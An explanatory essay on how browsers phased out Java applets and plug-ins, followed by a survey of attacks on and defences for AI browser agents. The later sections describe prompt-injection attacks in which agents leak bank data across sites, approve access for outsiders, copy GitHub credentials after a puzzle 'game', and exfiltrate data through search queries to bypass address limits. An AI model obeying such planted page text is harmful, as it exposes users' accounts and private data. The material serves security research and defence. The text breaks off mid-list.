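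OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) traces the removal of applets from the JDK. JDK 11 removed appletviewer, a tool for testing applets without a browser and the last way to run an applet using the JDK. In JDK 17, JEP 398 formally marked the applet classes for deletion. JDK 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025, so Java could no longer confine an applet even if a browser had loaded one. JDK 26 then deleted the classes, under a proposal owned by Philip Race of Oracle.

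Inside Java calls the whole effort "a 10 year project". Much of the work was maintenance, such as rewriting thousands of tests that used applets. Some desktop programs also depended on the applet classes, for instance to play sounds, and Oracle added a replacement for that purpose in JDK 25. OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 504* warns that programs that still use the applet classes will neither run nor compile on the Java version that removes them. By then this was a problem for a few maintainers of old code, since the public had lost applets years earlier, when browsers stopped loading them.

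### Why the browser makers did not need Oracle's consent

NPAPI consisted of about fifteen functions that a plug-in provided and the browser called. An applet could not start itself, so it ran only if the browser called those functions.

This made the browser a control point, where Google could disable applets without having to find them all, judge which were dangerous or persuade their owners to take them down. Google also didn't need to change the copy of Java on anyone's computer, which went on running other programs. Oracle could in theory have written a new plug-in for each browser's own extension system, but it declined because developers would have needed a different version of every applet for each browser, and each version could have done only part of what the old one did.

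But each browser maker controlled only its own browser. In a comment on Coates's announcement, an eBay seller wrote that Firefox would no longer print his postage labels, so he had printed them from Internet Explorer. Other commenters threatened to leave Firefox for good. A company that removed applets on its own risked losing users to competitors that kept them, and those users would still have faced the danger for a while.

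The companies do not seem to have made a formal agreement to avoid this, but they did watch one another. In its 2013 announcement, Google cited Mozilla's click-to-play plan as evidence that the web was ready. Mozilla cited Chrome and Edge in its 2015 announcement, and Oracle cited the browser makers as a group. Each removal probably made the next one easier, since a website that had already lost its Chrome visitors had a strong reason to replace its applet. Even so, Safari did not remove applet support until three years after Chrome did.

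There is no sign that browser makers earned anything from Java, which belonged to another company, so they gave up little by dropping it. But Google also removed the interface that its own Google Talk and Google Earth plug-ins relied on, and these were among the six popular plug-ins affected. Google was willing to inconvenience itself when it had another way to deliver the same service.

### Whether security failures ended applets

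The obvious explanation for the end of applets is their security record. Taft (2016) reported in *Oracle Dropping Java Browser Plug-In in JDK 9* that browsers were phasing out NPAPI for various reasons, "primarily security". The order of events gives this some support. Java was the only one of the six popular plug-ins on Google's list that Chrome had already blocked for security reasons. Firefox 26 also singled out Java in this way in December 2013, at the end of a year of heavy attacks on it.

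The removal of NPAPI ended applets in Chrome and Firefox, and this was a separate decision from restricting Java. It also ended support for the Silverlight, Unity and Google Earth plug-ins, none of which Google had blocked as a security risk. A secure applet sandbox would therefore probably not have saved the Java plug-in, unless Google had been willing to maintain an ageing interface for it. Google's complaints about crashes and complicated code would have applied however secure Java was.

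The timing supports the same conclusion. Attacks on Java fell during 2014, after Oracle had tightened its defaults, but Google did not reconsider. When Schuh confirmed the final schedule that November, he cited the decline in usage as the reason and gave no figures on attacks.

Low use made it feasible to remove applets, but fear of attacks had helped to reduce that use, so the two causes are hard to separate. Chrome users had to get past a security block before they could launch an applet, and the block became more awkward in mid-2014. Oracle was blocking unsigned applets at the same time. Java's share of users fell by more than half between September 2013 and October 2014, and some of that fall must have come from people who gave up or websites that switched to something else because of the warnings.

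JEP 289 describes the Applet API as "rapidly becoming irrelevant" because browser makers were removing support for the plug-in, so the phrase shouldn't be read as a sign that developers had simply lost interest. The document explains why Oracle gave up on applets, but it offers little evidence of why Google and Mozilla had done so first.

### The comparison with Flash

Flash helps to separate the two causes, because attackers also exploited it heavily but far more people depended on it. In March 2013 Krebs on Security (2013) advised readers to restrict both plug-ins, but conceded that doing without Flash was often impractical because most websites used it. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Mozilla Adding Much Needed Opt-In Option for Firefox Plugins* said that over 99% of internet users had Flash installed. Java was very widely installed too, so the difference was how many people's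 usual websites would immediately break without the plug-in.

Mozilla openly said in October 2015 that it would exempt Flash from its removal of plug-ins because Flash was "still a common part of the Web experience for most users". Three months earlier, Firefox had blocked Flash over a security flaw for which Adobe had no fix, as a photograph in Vanian (2016) shows. Some users commenting on Mozilla's 2013 plan had already called it pointless to restrict other plug-ins while exempting the one that attackers used most on Windows and that crashed the browser most often.

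Flash also received more help because it was popular. Chrome included its own copy of Flash, which ran through a newer interface than NPAPI, and Edge also had Flash built in, as eTeknix reported. Mozilla worked with Adobe to improve Flash's sandbox and stability, but worked with Oracle on a smooth transition for websites that needed to stop using Java. Mozilla said it treated the plug-ins differently because of how many people used them, though the difference may also partly reflect how repairable each one was.

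Flash later went through much the same stages as Java. In August 2016, Mozilla began blocking inessential Flash content, starting with a short list of items that websites could replace with ordinary web code. It planned to require users to click before any Flash content would run in 2017. Mozilla matched each restriction to what the web could already replace. For example, it would not block the Flash code that advertisers used to check whether an advertisement was visible until Firefox had a built-in feature for the same job.

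In 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020, which gave websites more than three years to prepare. Safari dropped Flash in September 2020. Adobe's player began blocking Flash content on 12 January 2021, and Firefox 85 removed the last of NPAPI the same month. Flash had lasted nearly four years longer than Java in Firefox, although attackers had long exploited it too. Browser makers were willing to restrict a dangerous plug-in within days, but they waited to remove it until most of its users had alternatives.

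## What happened to Java, its users and its attackers afterwards

Java remained one of the most widely used programming languages after browsers dropped applets. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, ranked it third in January 2026, behind JavaScript and Python. The ranking combines activity on GitHub with discussion on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. RedMonk has doubts about both sources, because Stack Overflow has lost ground to AI coding tools and the latest GitHub figures showed a drop that the firm could not explain. The ranking is also slow to reflect change because it includes years of accumulated activity. JetBrains' *The State of Java 2025*, which is based on a survey of more than 5,000 developers, also puts Java among the five most-used languages.

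Most of this work is on servers. In the JetBrains survey, 57% of Java developers built services that other programs call, and 47% wrote application logic. Only 21% used Java for user interfaces, which is what most applets were. Java also remained in use on the desktop. Oracle (2020) reaffirmed that Swing and AWT, the toolkits that draw a Java program's windows and buttons, were core parts of Java. Both still worked after the applet classes were deleted in 2026.

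### What replaced applets

Java Web Start, Oracle's first suggested substitute for applets, did not last. When OpenJDK deprecated the Applet API in JDK 9, in 2017, it pointed developers to Web Start or to installable applications. With Web Start, the user clicked a link and the browser downloaded a small file describing a program. A separate tool then fetched the program and ran it in its own window. Unsigned programs ran in almost the same sandbox as applets. Because Web Start needed no plug-in, Oracle had assured developers in 2016 that Web Start applications would "not be affected by these changes".

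In 2018 Oracle left both the plug-in and Web Start out of JDK 11. A company that had moved its software to Web Start on the previous year's advice had to move it again, adopt an open-source replacement such as OpenWebStart, or stay on Java 8, where Oracle supports Web Start until December 2030.

Oracle now recommends jpackage installers, which include a private copy of Java. Web pages cannot reach that copy, unlike the shared one that the plug-in used. But an installed program normally has all the user's rights and no sandbox, and its developer has to release a new version whenever Oracle fixes a flaw in Java. Installing a program makes sense for accounting software that staff use every day, but not for viewing a chessboard on a web page.

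JavaScript, which is a separate language despite its name, replaced Java on web pages. Browsers have run it since the 1990s, and their makers gradually enabled it to play video and draw three-dimensional graphics without a plug-in. WebAssembly later let browsers run programs written in languages such as C++, also without a plug-in. Google gave up Native Client, its own technology for running compiled code in a sandbox inside Chrome, and told developers in 2017 to use WebAssembly instead.

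By 2019 Azul, which sells its own versions of Java, was giving the same advice. Its *No Longer the Applet of the Developer's Eye* told anyone still using applets to move to web code, most likely HTML, JavaScript and CSS, as quickly as possible. So website visitors kept most of what applets had given them, though developers had to rewrite their programs in another language. They could still use Java, but mainly for other work.

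### How browsers confine code themselves

Like a Java applet, JavaScript is a stranger's code that runs as soon as someone opens a page. Switching from applets to JavaScript made people safer because browsers confine JavaScript differently.

An NPAPI plug-in ran with the user's own rights, so it could read any file the user could. Only Java's sandbox kept an applet from doing the same, and an applet that escaped the sandbox usually met no further barrier. Current browsers run a page's scripts in a separate process, and the operating system denies that process most access to files and devices. A script that needs a file has to ask the browser, which lets the user choose one. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine therefore controls only the restricted process and usually needs a second flaw to get out of it. WebAssembly programs are limited further, because each works in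 its own block of memory and can call only the functions the page gives it.

Java also had its own unreliable updater, whereas a browser maker writes both the JavaScript engine and its sandbox, and delivers fixes for both with the browser. JavaScript in the browser also has no equivalent of the signed applet.

Browser code still has flaws, and browser makers have to fix some that attackers are already using. A reader commenting on Duncan (2015), *After Flash, what will exploit kits focus on next?*, predicted that attackers would go after HTML5, the newer generation of web features, because its specification was huge and hardly anyone had searched it for weaknesses.

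### The applets that stayed in use

Organisations with internal software found it much harder to stop using applets. Administrators who commented on Duncan's article in 2015 listed security equipment they could manage only through Java or Flash, including a Cisco firewall tool. One wrote that they could not do their jobs without the plug-ins.

Many such organisations kept Internet Explorer for this purpose. Microsoft ended support for it on 15 June 2022 and disabled it on some versions of Windows 10, but offered an "Internet Explorer mode" inside Edge. Oracle's *How do I make Java Plug-in work in IE mode* explains that the Java 8 plug-in works there. Edge launched without plug-in support, but it can now run applets for people who set up this mode.

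Other companies sell ways to keep using applets. CheerpJ's *How to access Enterprise Java Applets* advertises an extension for Chrome and Edge that runs old applets without the plug-in or an installed copy of Java, and reports more than 150,000 users. CheerpJ rebuilt the Java virtual machine in JavaScript and WebAssembly, so the browser confines the applet like any other page content. If this had existed in 2013, browsers might have been able to drop the plug-in and keep applets.

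Oracle still updates the plug-in in Java 8 but may remove it at any time, according to its support roadmap, updated in April 2026. Full support was limited to five years from the release of Java 8 in March 2014. This explains most of the apparent disagreement between Oracle and Azul over whether the plug-in is still supported. Azul wrote in 2019 that Oracle had ended support that March, so paying for Java 8 was no longer a viable option for applet users. Oracle's Inside Java wrote in December 2025 that JDK 8 updates "continue to support applets".

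Azul is therefore right about the support contract, and Inside Java is right that the software still works and receives updates. Oracle's *Notice for Demantra Customers Regarding Java SE 8 End of Java Plugin*, written for users of one of its business products, adds that customers could still report applet problems after March 2019 but would get less help. Azul went too far in ruling out Java 8 altogether, but a company that relies on it has no guaranteed end date to plan around, and Oracle warned in 2020 that it might remove the plug-in with little or no notice.

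It is hard to say how many people are in this position. In the JetBrains survey, 31% of Java developers regularly used Java 8 in 2025, down from 83% in 2019, but most of them probably use it for reasons other than applets. Azul's *Applet Worksheet*, a form for companies changing their Java supplier, notes that applications containing applets still exist and can cause trouble when companies migrate their desktops.

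Deleting the applet classes in JDK 26 also broke software that had nothing to do with web pages. A user reported that JaamSim, a simulation program, did not work on Macs with Java 26. In *MacOS JDK 26 Removed the applet class*, a post on the forum of the graphics library JOGL, hharrison wrote that the cause seemed to be a part of the library that still referred to the old applet class. Another forum member found that JDK 27 had removed a related internal class, but this time the program only logged an error and kept working. A maintainer promised to remove the leftover code.

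### Where the attackers went

Most attackers who used malicious web pages moved from Java to Flash. Microsoft (2016) counted the harmful objects it detected on such pages. Java applets made up almost half of them in some quarters of 2014 and a negligible share by the end of 2015. Flash accounted for 93.3% in the first quarter of 2015 and 99.2% that autumn.

Studies of exploit kits found the same shift. The Register's *Exploit kit writers turn away from Java, go all-in on Adobe Flash* (2016) reports figures from the technology company NTT showing that, of the ten flaws the kits targeted most in 2013, eight were in Java and one was in Flash. In 2015 all ten were in Flash. Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash*, which analysed more than 100 kits, found only eight Flash flaws in its top ten for 2015 and named Internet Explorer and Silverlight as other major targets.

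Exploit kits stopped using Java before browsers stopped supporting it. Duncan, a security researcher who deliberately infected test machines to study the kits, recorded when each one last sent a Java exploit. For six major kits, those dates fell between 15 August and 25 September 2014. Chrome turned off NPAPI in April 2015. When Internet Explorer began blocking outdated Java on 9 September 2014, four of the six kits had already sent their last recorded Java exploit, although Microsoft had announced the block in August.

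Java exploits declined before browsers removed plug-ins, so the removal can't explain the decline. Oracle's block on unsigned applets, in force since January 2014, is a better explanation, and Microsoft mentions it along with its own measures. A shortage of new flaws may also have contributed. Heimdal Security (2015) quotes Cisco's finding that no new Java exploit appeared in 2014 before a patch was available. But Heimdal also warned in 2015 that Java flaws were accumulating again, and exploits still did not become common again, probably because the restrictions on applets made new flaws less useful to attackers.

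Removal added protection for people with old software. Every common Java exploit that Microsoft saw in late 2015 used a flaw that Oracle had fixed years before. The most common still targeted CVE-2012-1723. A browser that cannot load the plug-in protects its user from such an attack even if the installed copy of Java is badly out of date.

Flash's share of attacks could reach 99% whether the total number of attacks rose or fell. There is some evidence that the total fell. Computerworld reported Cisco's finding that hits from exploit kits dropped by 88% between May and November 2014, when the kits gave up Java. If criminals had simply switched from Java to Flash, hits should have stayed about the same. However, police had also arrested the alleged author of Blackhole, once the leading kit, and Cisco's researchers noted that no other kit became as prevalent. The drop covers only half a year,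 and in July 2015 Duncan could still infect a Windows machine with ransomware through a recent Flash flaw.

Some attackers left the browser. In *Are Exploit Kits Doomed?*, Global Security Mag reported the security company F-Secure's forecast that exploit kits would decline as easy flaws ran out and criminals would rely more on email attachments. Office documents containing malicious macros, which are small programs stored in a document, had reappeared in 2015 after more than a decade of little use. These attacks require the victim to open a file and often to click through a warning, so they take more work for the attacker than a hacked page that silently starts an applet. The danger to users from Java in the browser nearly disappeared, but part of it moved elsewhere, and nobody seems to have measured how much.

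### Log4Shell and the risk that remained

Java on servers also had serious flaws. The best known, Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log what they do. In 2013 the volunteers who maintain Log4j had accepted a new feature that could replace certain text in a log message with data from another server.

An attacker could exploit this by typing a specially written phrase into, for example, the name field of a login form. When the program logged the name, the phrase caused Log4j to load Java code from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker needed no password and no click from a user. Log4j treated a stranger's text as an instruction, which is also the weakness behind prompt injection. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, the same as the applet flaw of January 2013.

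The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, describes how hard it was to respond. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages, and there was no list of who used it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, though some of the scanning at the time came from security researchers. Researchers found further flaws in Log4j, so organisations had to update it several times within weeks.

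The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It cautioned that few organisations collected information about such attacks, and it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* supports that expectation, reporting that about 13% of the nearly 300 million Log4j downloads from the main public library of Java components in 2025 still contained the flaw. Many downloads are automatic and never become a running service, so the figure does not give the number of exposed servers.

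Nobody could have ended Log4Shell as Google ended applets in Chrome, because Log4j had no central point of control. Each organisation had to find and update its own copies. Businesses depended on systems that used Log4j, so they could not simply withdraw it, let alone Java. The withdrawal of applets had protected web users from one route of attack, but it did not protect companies whose servers ran Java.

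### Why Java could drop the Security Manager

Log4Shell let attackers run their own code on servers where the Security Manager was usually switched off. Java had always left it off by default for programs that people started themselves, and few people turned it on.

*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), which proposed deprecating Java's Security Manager, explains that the tool was supposed to stop malicious code from elsewhere and to limit the damage from mistakes in a company's own code. The first purpose had largely disappeared with applets, and the tool was too awkward for the second. A developer who wanted to restrict a program to one folder also had to list every other permission the program needed, including those its libraries needed. The checks also slowed programs down. Mullan names only a few products that came with their own permission rules, such as the search software Elasticsearch and the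 web server Tomcat.

Java's maintainers, meanwhile, had to keep the Security Manager working. Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486* that more than 1,000 methods in the Java library had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to claim extra permissions to work. The maintainers reviewed every change to these methods. Yet few applications turned the Security Manager on, and most of those granted their code every permission. When JDK 17 began printing warnings about the Security Manager's removal, hardly anyone objected.

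JDK 24, released in March 2025, permanently disabled the Security Manager. A program that tries to start with it enabled now stops with an error. OpenJDK offers no replacement inside Java and recommends confining the whole program from outside, with containers or operating-system controls. This is close to the operating-system approach that Dean and colleagues contrasted with Java's in 1996.

The maintainers are also removing other features from Java's early years, when its designers expected code and objects to move freely between machines. One of these, a kind of applet for managing servers, was hardly used before OpenJDK removed it in Java 23. Releases before JDK 24 keep the Security Manager, so the applets that companies still run on Java 8 still have the same sandbox.

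## How browser agents work, how they are attacked and what repairs exist

Java's Security Manager was exposed to attack by the applets it was meant to restrict. Browser agents have a comparable weakness because the same model reads untrusted web pages and decides what to do in the user's accounts. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, most developers seem to have focused on making that model resist prompt injection. In 2026, researchers measured how often this defense fails and began building checks outside the model.

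### One task from request to result

*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, illustrates a typical task with BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. The user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the agent to email a summary of the article.

The user types this request into a panel beside the page. The panel passes it to the harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to the browser. The harness turns the request into a query and sends it to the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers.

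Next, the harness has to show the model the article. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two ways to do this, which some agents combine. The harness can send a screenshot, and the model answers with the coordinates of the spot to click. Or it can send text, often taken from the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Submit button becomes one line of text with its type, its name and a reference such as "e12".

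The model replies with an action, such as clicking element e12 or typing text into a field. The harness performs the action, takes a new snapshot of the page and sends it to the model. This loop continues until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user. When the agent opens Gmail, the browser attaches the user's cookies to its requests, so the agent works in the user's logged-in session.

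The model still needs the article when it writes the email, so the harness keeps an interaction history. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* describes this history as a record of the user's instructions, what the agent observed and how it responded at each step. The history lets the agent complete tasks across several websites, but it also carries data from one site to the next. The same-origin policy does not stop the agent from reading one site and then writing to another, because the policy restricts scripts.

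Turning a page into text or a picture also removes distinctions that browsers enforce. In a browser, a link can open a page and a form can send data, but a plain paragraph can do neither, whatever its wording. As Iqbal points out, the model receives an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button as the same kind of text, so words in the advertisement can lead the agent to press the button. According to a figure Iqbal cites, 92% of pages include content from other companies.

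### Products that read and products that act

The seven products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested in January and February 2026 gave their models very different powers. The table lists ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, twice because its Agent Mode behaved differently.

| Product | Read other sites embedded in the page | Typed into the page when the user asked | Typed into the page when the page asked |
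|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Atlas, normal mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

Firefox, Edge and Brave gave the model limited text and, it seems, no way to act on the page, so they were closer to chat windows than to browser agents. They still carried some risk, since Copilot in Edge freely read several tabs from different sites, which no other product did. But even a page that manipulated Copilot could not make it submit a form, though the same limit kept Copilot from doing useful tasks such as booking a flight.

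The other products used the browser much as a person does. All seven had access to the same pages as the signed-in user, although in Atlas's Agent Mode the user first had to turn on a logged-in setting.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not always tell whether a product was unable to do something or its model had refused. Firefox was clear because it displayed the exact text it sent to the model. Atlas was less clear, since its normal mode sometimes included embedded content in summaries in early experiments but later stopped. This change suggests that the limit came from the model's guardrails, which a better-worded prompt may get past.

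### Stealing data from another website

The main attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe works only if the agent can read embedded sites and the prompt injection succeeds. The attacker's page contains a frame, an area that displays another website, such as the user's bank, and text telling the agent to include the frame's contents in any summary and enter that summary into a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both sites and fills in the form, which automatically sends the data to the attacker. This doesn't trigger the browser's enforcement of the same-origin policy, because no script on the attacker's page reads the frame.

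Many sites refuse to load inside another site's frame, or load there without the user's login. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore worry more about the reverse case, in which a malicious advertisement in a frame steals from the page around it. They carried out both attacks on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test pages.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the attack, but their models refused the simple instructions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner put on the page. The researchers were not trying to write sophisticated injections, so these refusals are little evidence of how the products would fare against a determined attacker.

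The same weakness could let one site make the agent submit a form on another. Several products also remembered pages from earlier conversations, which created a risk even without injection. A fake bank page could leave a false telephone number in that memory, and weeks later the agent might give the user that number as the bank's own.

The researchers notified every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI, which has since retired Atlas, declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn most strongly against Claude in Chrome because it could run its own code inside web pages.

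### How often agents leak data

In June 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* introduced SOPBench, a benchmark for leaks between websites. In its main test, the agent first handles private information on one site, such as a bank, an airline or a pharmacy. The user then directs the agent to a second site, such as Reddit or GitHub, where an attacker has planted instructions. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes into the second site the exact data the attacker wanted.

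The researchers paired ten kinds of private site with five kinds of site where a leak would do harm. They tested five browser agents with six models between them. They ran BrowserOS and two older research systems 100 times for each pairing and model. The commercial products, Comet and Atlas, needed a person to operate them, so each pairing got only three runs per model.

Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150. The leak rate for BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the pair of sites. It was highest on Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole form. On Reddit it was at most 42% with handwritten injections, but reached 73% when another model repeatedly rewrote the injection and kept the most successful versions.

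Most of the websites were imitations generated by GPT-5.4, and agents might be easier or harder to fool on them than on real sites. A smaller test of BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages gave leak rates between 40% and 100%, so the artificial pages do not seem to explain the result.

BrowserOS also leaked data in every run of one test that had no attacker. The page in that test had another site embedded in it, and the user asked the agent to summarise everything on the page and write the summary into a text box there, so an agent that did exactly what the user asked would leak the embedded data. When BrowserOS visited the two sites one after the other, again with no planted instructions, it leaked nothing. The 100% figure shows that the browser had no rule against such a transfer, but it does not show that agents generally leak private data on their own.

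An agent in a logged-in session can do more than read and copy data. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether an agent would give an outsider lasting access to an account. In one scenario, a support engineer asks for a summary of a page that contains a two-sentence note claiming that an unfinished access review is holding up the work. The agent follows a link to another site and clicks "Approve access" for a company that the engineer never mentioned.

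In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup, and the page supplies an outside address where the service will send billing data. The agents, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the malicious one.

Hossen's test service never asked for a password or a second confirmation, as a real service might. The notes are still troubling because they did not tell the agent to ignore the user and resembled what an honest colleague could have written. This supports Christodorescu and colleagues' point about users who want their agents to pick up further instructions along the way. A model that refused all such notes would be safer but worse at office work.

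### What security companies found

In January 2026 Trail of Bits reported attacks on several products, which it did not name because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. In one, when the user asked for a summary, a malicious Instagram message made the agent pass on the user's contacts or parts of other messages. In another, a web page silently logged the user into the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information. Some products restricted which addresses the agent could contact. The testers got around this by putting the stolen data into a Google search and adding rare search terms that the attacker could monitor.

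LayerX, another security company, attacked six products in June by presenting the attack to their agents as a game. In *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, Mascellino (2026) explains that a web page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. After solving it, the agent received an instruction to open a page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's GitHub account, and all six agents copied login credentials from it. The test used a harmless file.

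LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic tried a fix that did not work. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond.

In September, researchers at Forever Security described BragJack, an attack that uses a malicious extension to send commands to a browser agent without having to fool its model. The agent's software in the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). The extension could insert its own code into that page and issue commands from there. It needed only two common permissions, but the victim had to have it installed. In Comet, the extension could direct the agent and read any file on the computer. Google had fixed the flaw in Chrome in January, and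 Microsoft fixed it in Edge in July. All five vendors paid rewards, totaling about $20,000.

Lee and colleagues found a related problem in two open-source browsers and seven extensions. In all nine products, an attacker who had taken over a page's confined process could use it to send the agent a forged user request, and so reach other sites without a second flaw. The attacker still needs a first flaw to take over the process, but researchers reported an average of one such flaw in Chrome every two months between 2023 and 2025. An agent can therefore undo one of the main improvements that browsers made after the applet.

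Both problems, however, are ordinary software bugs that vendors can fix in the usual ways. Lee and colleagues recommend, for example, that the agent's software check where a user request came from. A successful prompt injection is harder to repair because the software works as designed and the model makes the wrong choice.

### Real attacks and success rates

Real attackers have shown some interest. Iqbal cites reports of live websites carrying injections aimed at agents. But there seems to be no public count of victims comparable to the 550,000 Macs that Flashback infected through Java. The best-known theft from a commercial product was a demonstration in which a comment on a public page led Comet to take a login code from the user's mailbox and post it. The Hacker News notes that nobody has seen BragJack outside the researchers' tests.

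The lack of known victims is not much reassurance so early on, since Flashback came 16 years after researchers first broke the applet sandbox.

The attack success rates Anthropic publishes have fallen quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that combined many known injection techniques. With Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic called even a 1% rate a meaningful risk. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the company reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic listed injection resistance among the model's largest gains in agent safety.

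A score of zero in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true rate could still be about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. Real attackers also adapt to a defence and keep trying.

Attacks succeeded far more often when repeated in an earlier Anthropic test of agents that control a computer's whole graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a general injection test, the security firm Gray Swan measured a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

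The academic tests described above used models older than Opus 5, so they cannot refute Anthropic's result. Still, their leak rates are far higher than those Anthropic was already reporting in 2025, probably partly because the attacks and safeguards differed. OpenAI does not expect training to eliminate prompt injection, which it calls "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a statement quoted by Iqbal.

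### Detectors, warnings and confirmation

Another defence is to scan each page for injections before the agent acts on it. SOPBench tested five such detectors on 500 pages with injections and 500 clean ones. Depending on the kind of site, WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the injected pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the clean ones, while BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the injected pages. None of the five kept both kinds of error low, and injection detectors cannot stop leaks that involve no injection.

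Telling the model the rules also gave uneven results. Hossen added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 still completed 7 of 10 attacks on the access screen. On a version of the pages with more obvious labels, the same instruction cut this to 1 in 10, so testing only on those pages would have made the instruction seem more effective than it was.

Many products ask the user to confirm important actions, and these requests stopped many of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple attacks. LayerX wants vendors to require confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people overlook warnings and tire of repeated requests. Java's permission dialogs for signed applets had the same problem.

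Browser agents add a difficulty because they may press the confirmation button themselves. The access screen in Hossen's experiment was a web page meant for the account holder, but the agent clicked it like any other page. To be useful, a confirmation therefore has to appear in a part of the browser that the agent cannot operate. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest this for future designs.

### Logged-out agents and blocked sites

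Agents without access to the user's accounts can do much less harm. Trail of Bits recommends, as a short-term measure, running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies or history. An injection could still make the agent give a false answer, but the agent would not be logged in to the user's email. The firm concedes that this removes much of the convenience that attracts people to these products. Users could log in within the separate browser when a task requires it, but each login brings back part of the risk.

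Vendors have chosen narrower limits. Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. This protects the most obvious target, but an attacker who reaches the user's email may find login codes and password-reset links for other sites.

Google tries to limit Chrome's agent to sites related to the current task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not establish how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision. Iqbal also points out that although Chrome hides unrelated sites' frames from the agent, an advertiser's script can write text directly into the main page, where the browser treats it as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, browsers' standard method attributed 58.7% of the elements from outside companies to the site itself.

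### Rules on where data may go

The most ambitious repairs assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and limit what the agent can do afterward. Trail of Bits proposes a simple version based on the same-origin policy. The browser would list every site whose content has entered the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests to any site. If it held one site, the agent could contact only that site, and if it held two or more, the agent could send no requests.

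This rule would stop most theft between websites, but also many ordinary tasks. For example, an agent that had read a news article and then opened Gmail would have two sites on its list, so it could not email a summary of the article.

SOPGuard, which the SOPBench researchers built into BrowserOS, is more flexible because it tracks individual pieces of data. It labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. When the model writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard prompts the model to list the earlier pieces it used and copies their labels to the new text. Before the agent types that text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with the page's address. If they differ, it pauses and asks the user for approval. In the Gmail example, the summary would carry the news site's label, so the user would have to approve it.

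SOPGuard reduced leaks on SOPBench to zero, made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer and had no measurable effect on how many tasks BrowserOS completed. It still relies on the model to identify where a text came from, and attacks designed to manipulate that step raised the leak rate only slightly. Weaker models made more mistakes at this step, so the result may not carry over to agents that use them.

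Zverev and colleagues point out a larger gap in SOPGuard, which checks only data moving between sites. An injection could make an agent post the user's private account details in a public comment on the same site, and every label would match. An injected product review could also trigger an unwanted purchase without moving any data between sites.

In their tests, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. For most of the attacks, once a planted instruction reached the model, the researchers replaced the model's reply with the actions the attacker wanted. The test therefore measures how much SOPGuard would stop if the model followed every planted instruction. Current models would not follow all of them.

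The SPIDES system depends on website owners to label each part of a page with whether it is trusted and who may read it. On a shop's page, for example, the product name would be trusted and public, a customer review untrusted, and the user's saved card details private. The harness shows the model the product name and replaces the review and the card details with placeholders.

The model can still use hidden text in two ways. It can send the text to a second model that has no tools, and the answer stays hidden too. Or it can ask to see the text, after which the harness treats everything the model does as possibly influenced by it. SPIDES then applies two rules:

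1. On a site where the user may have an account, the agent can click or submit a form only if no untrusted text could have influenced the action.
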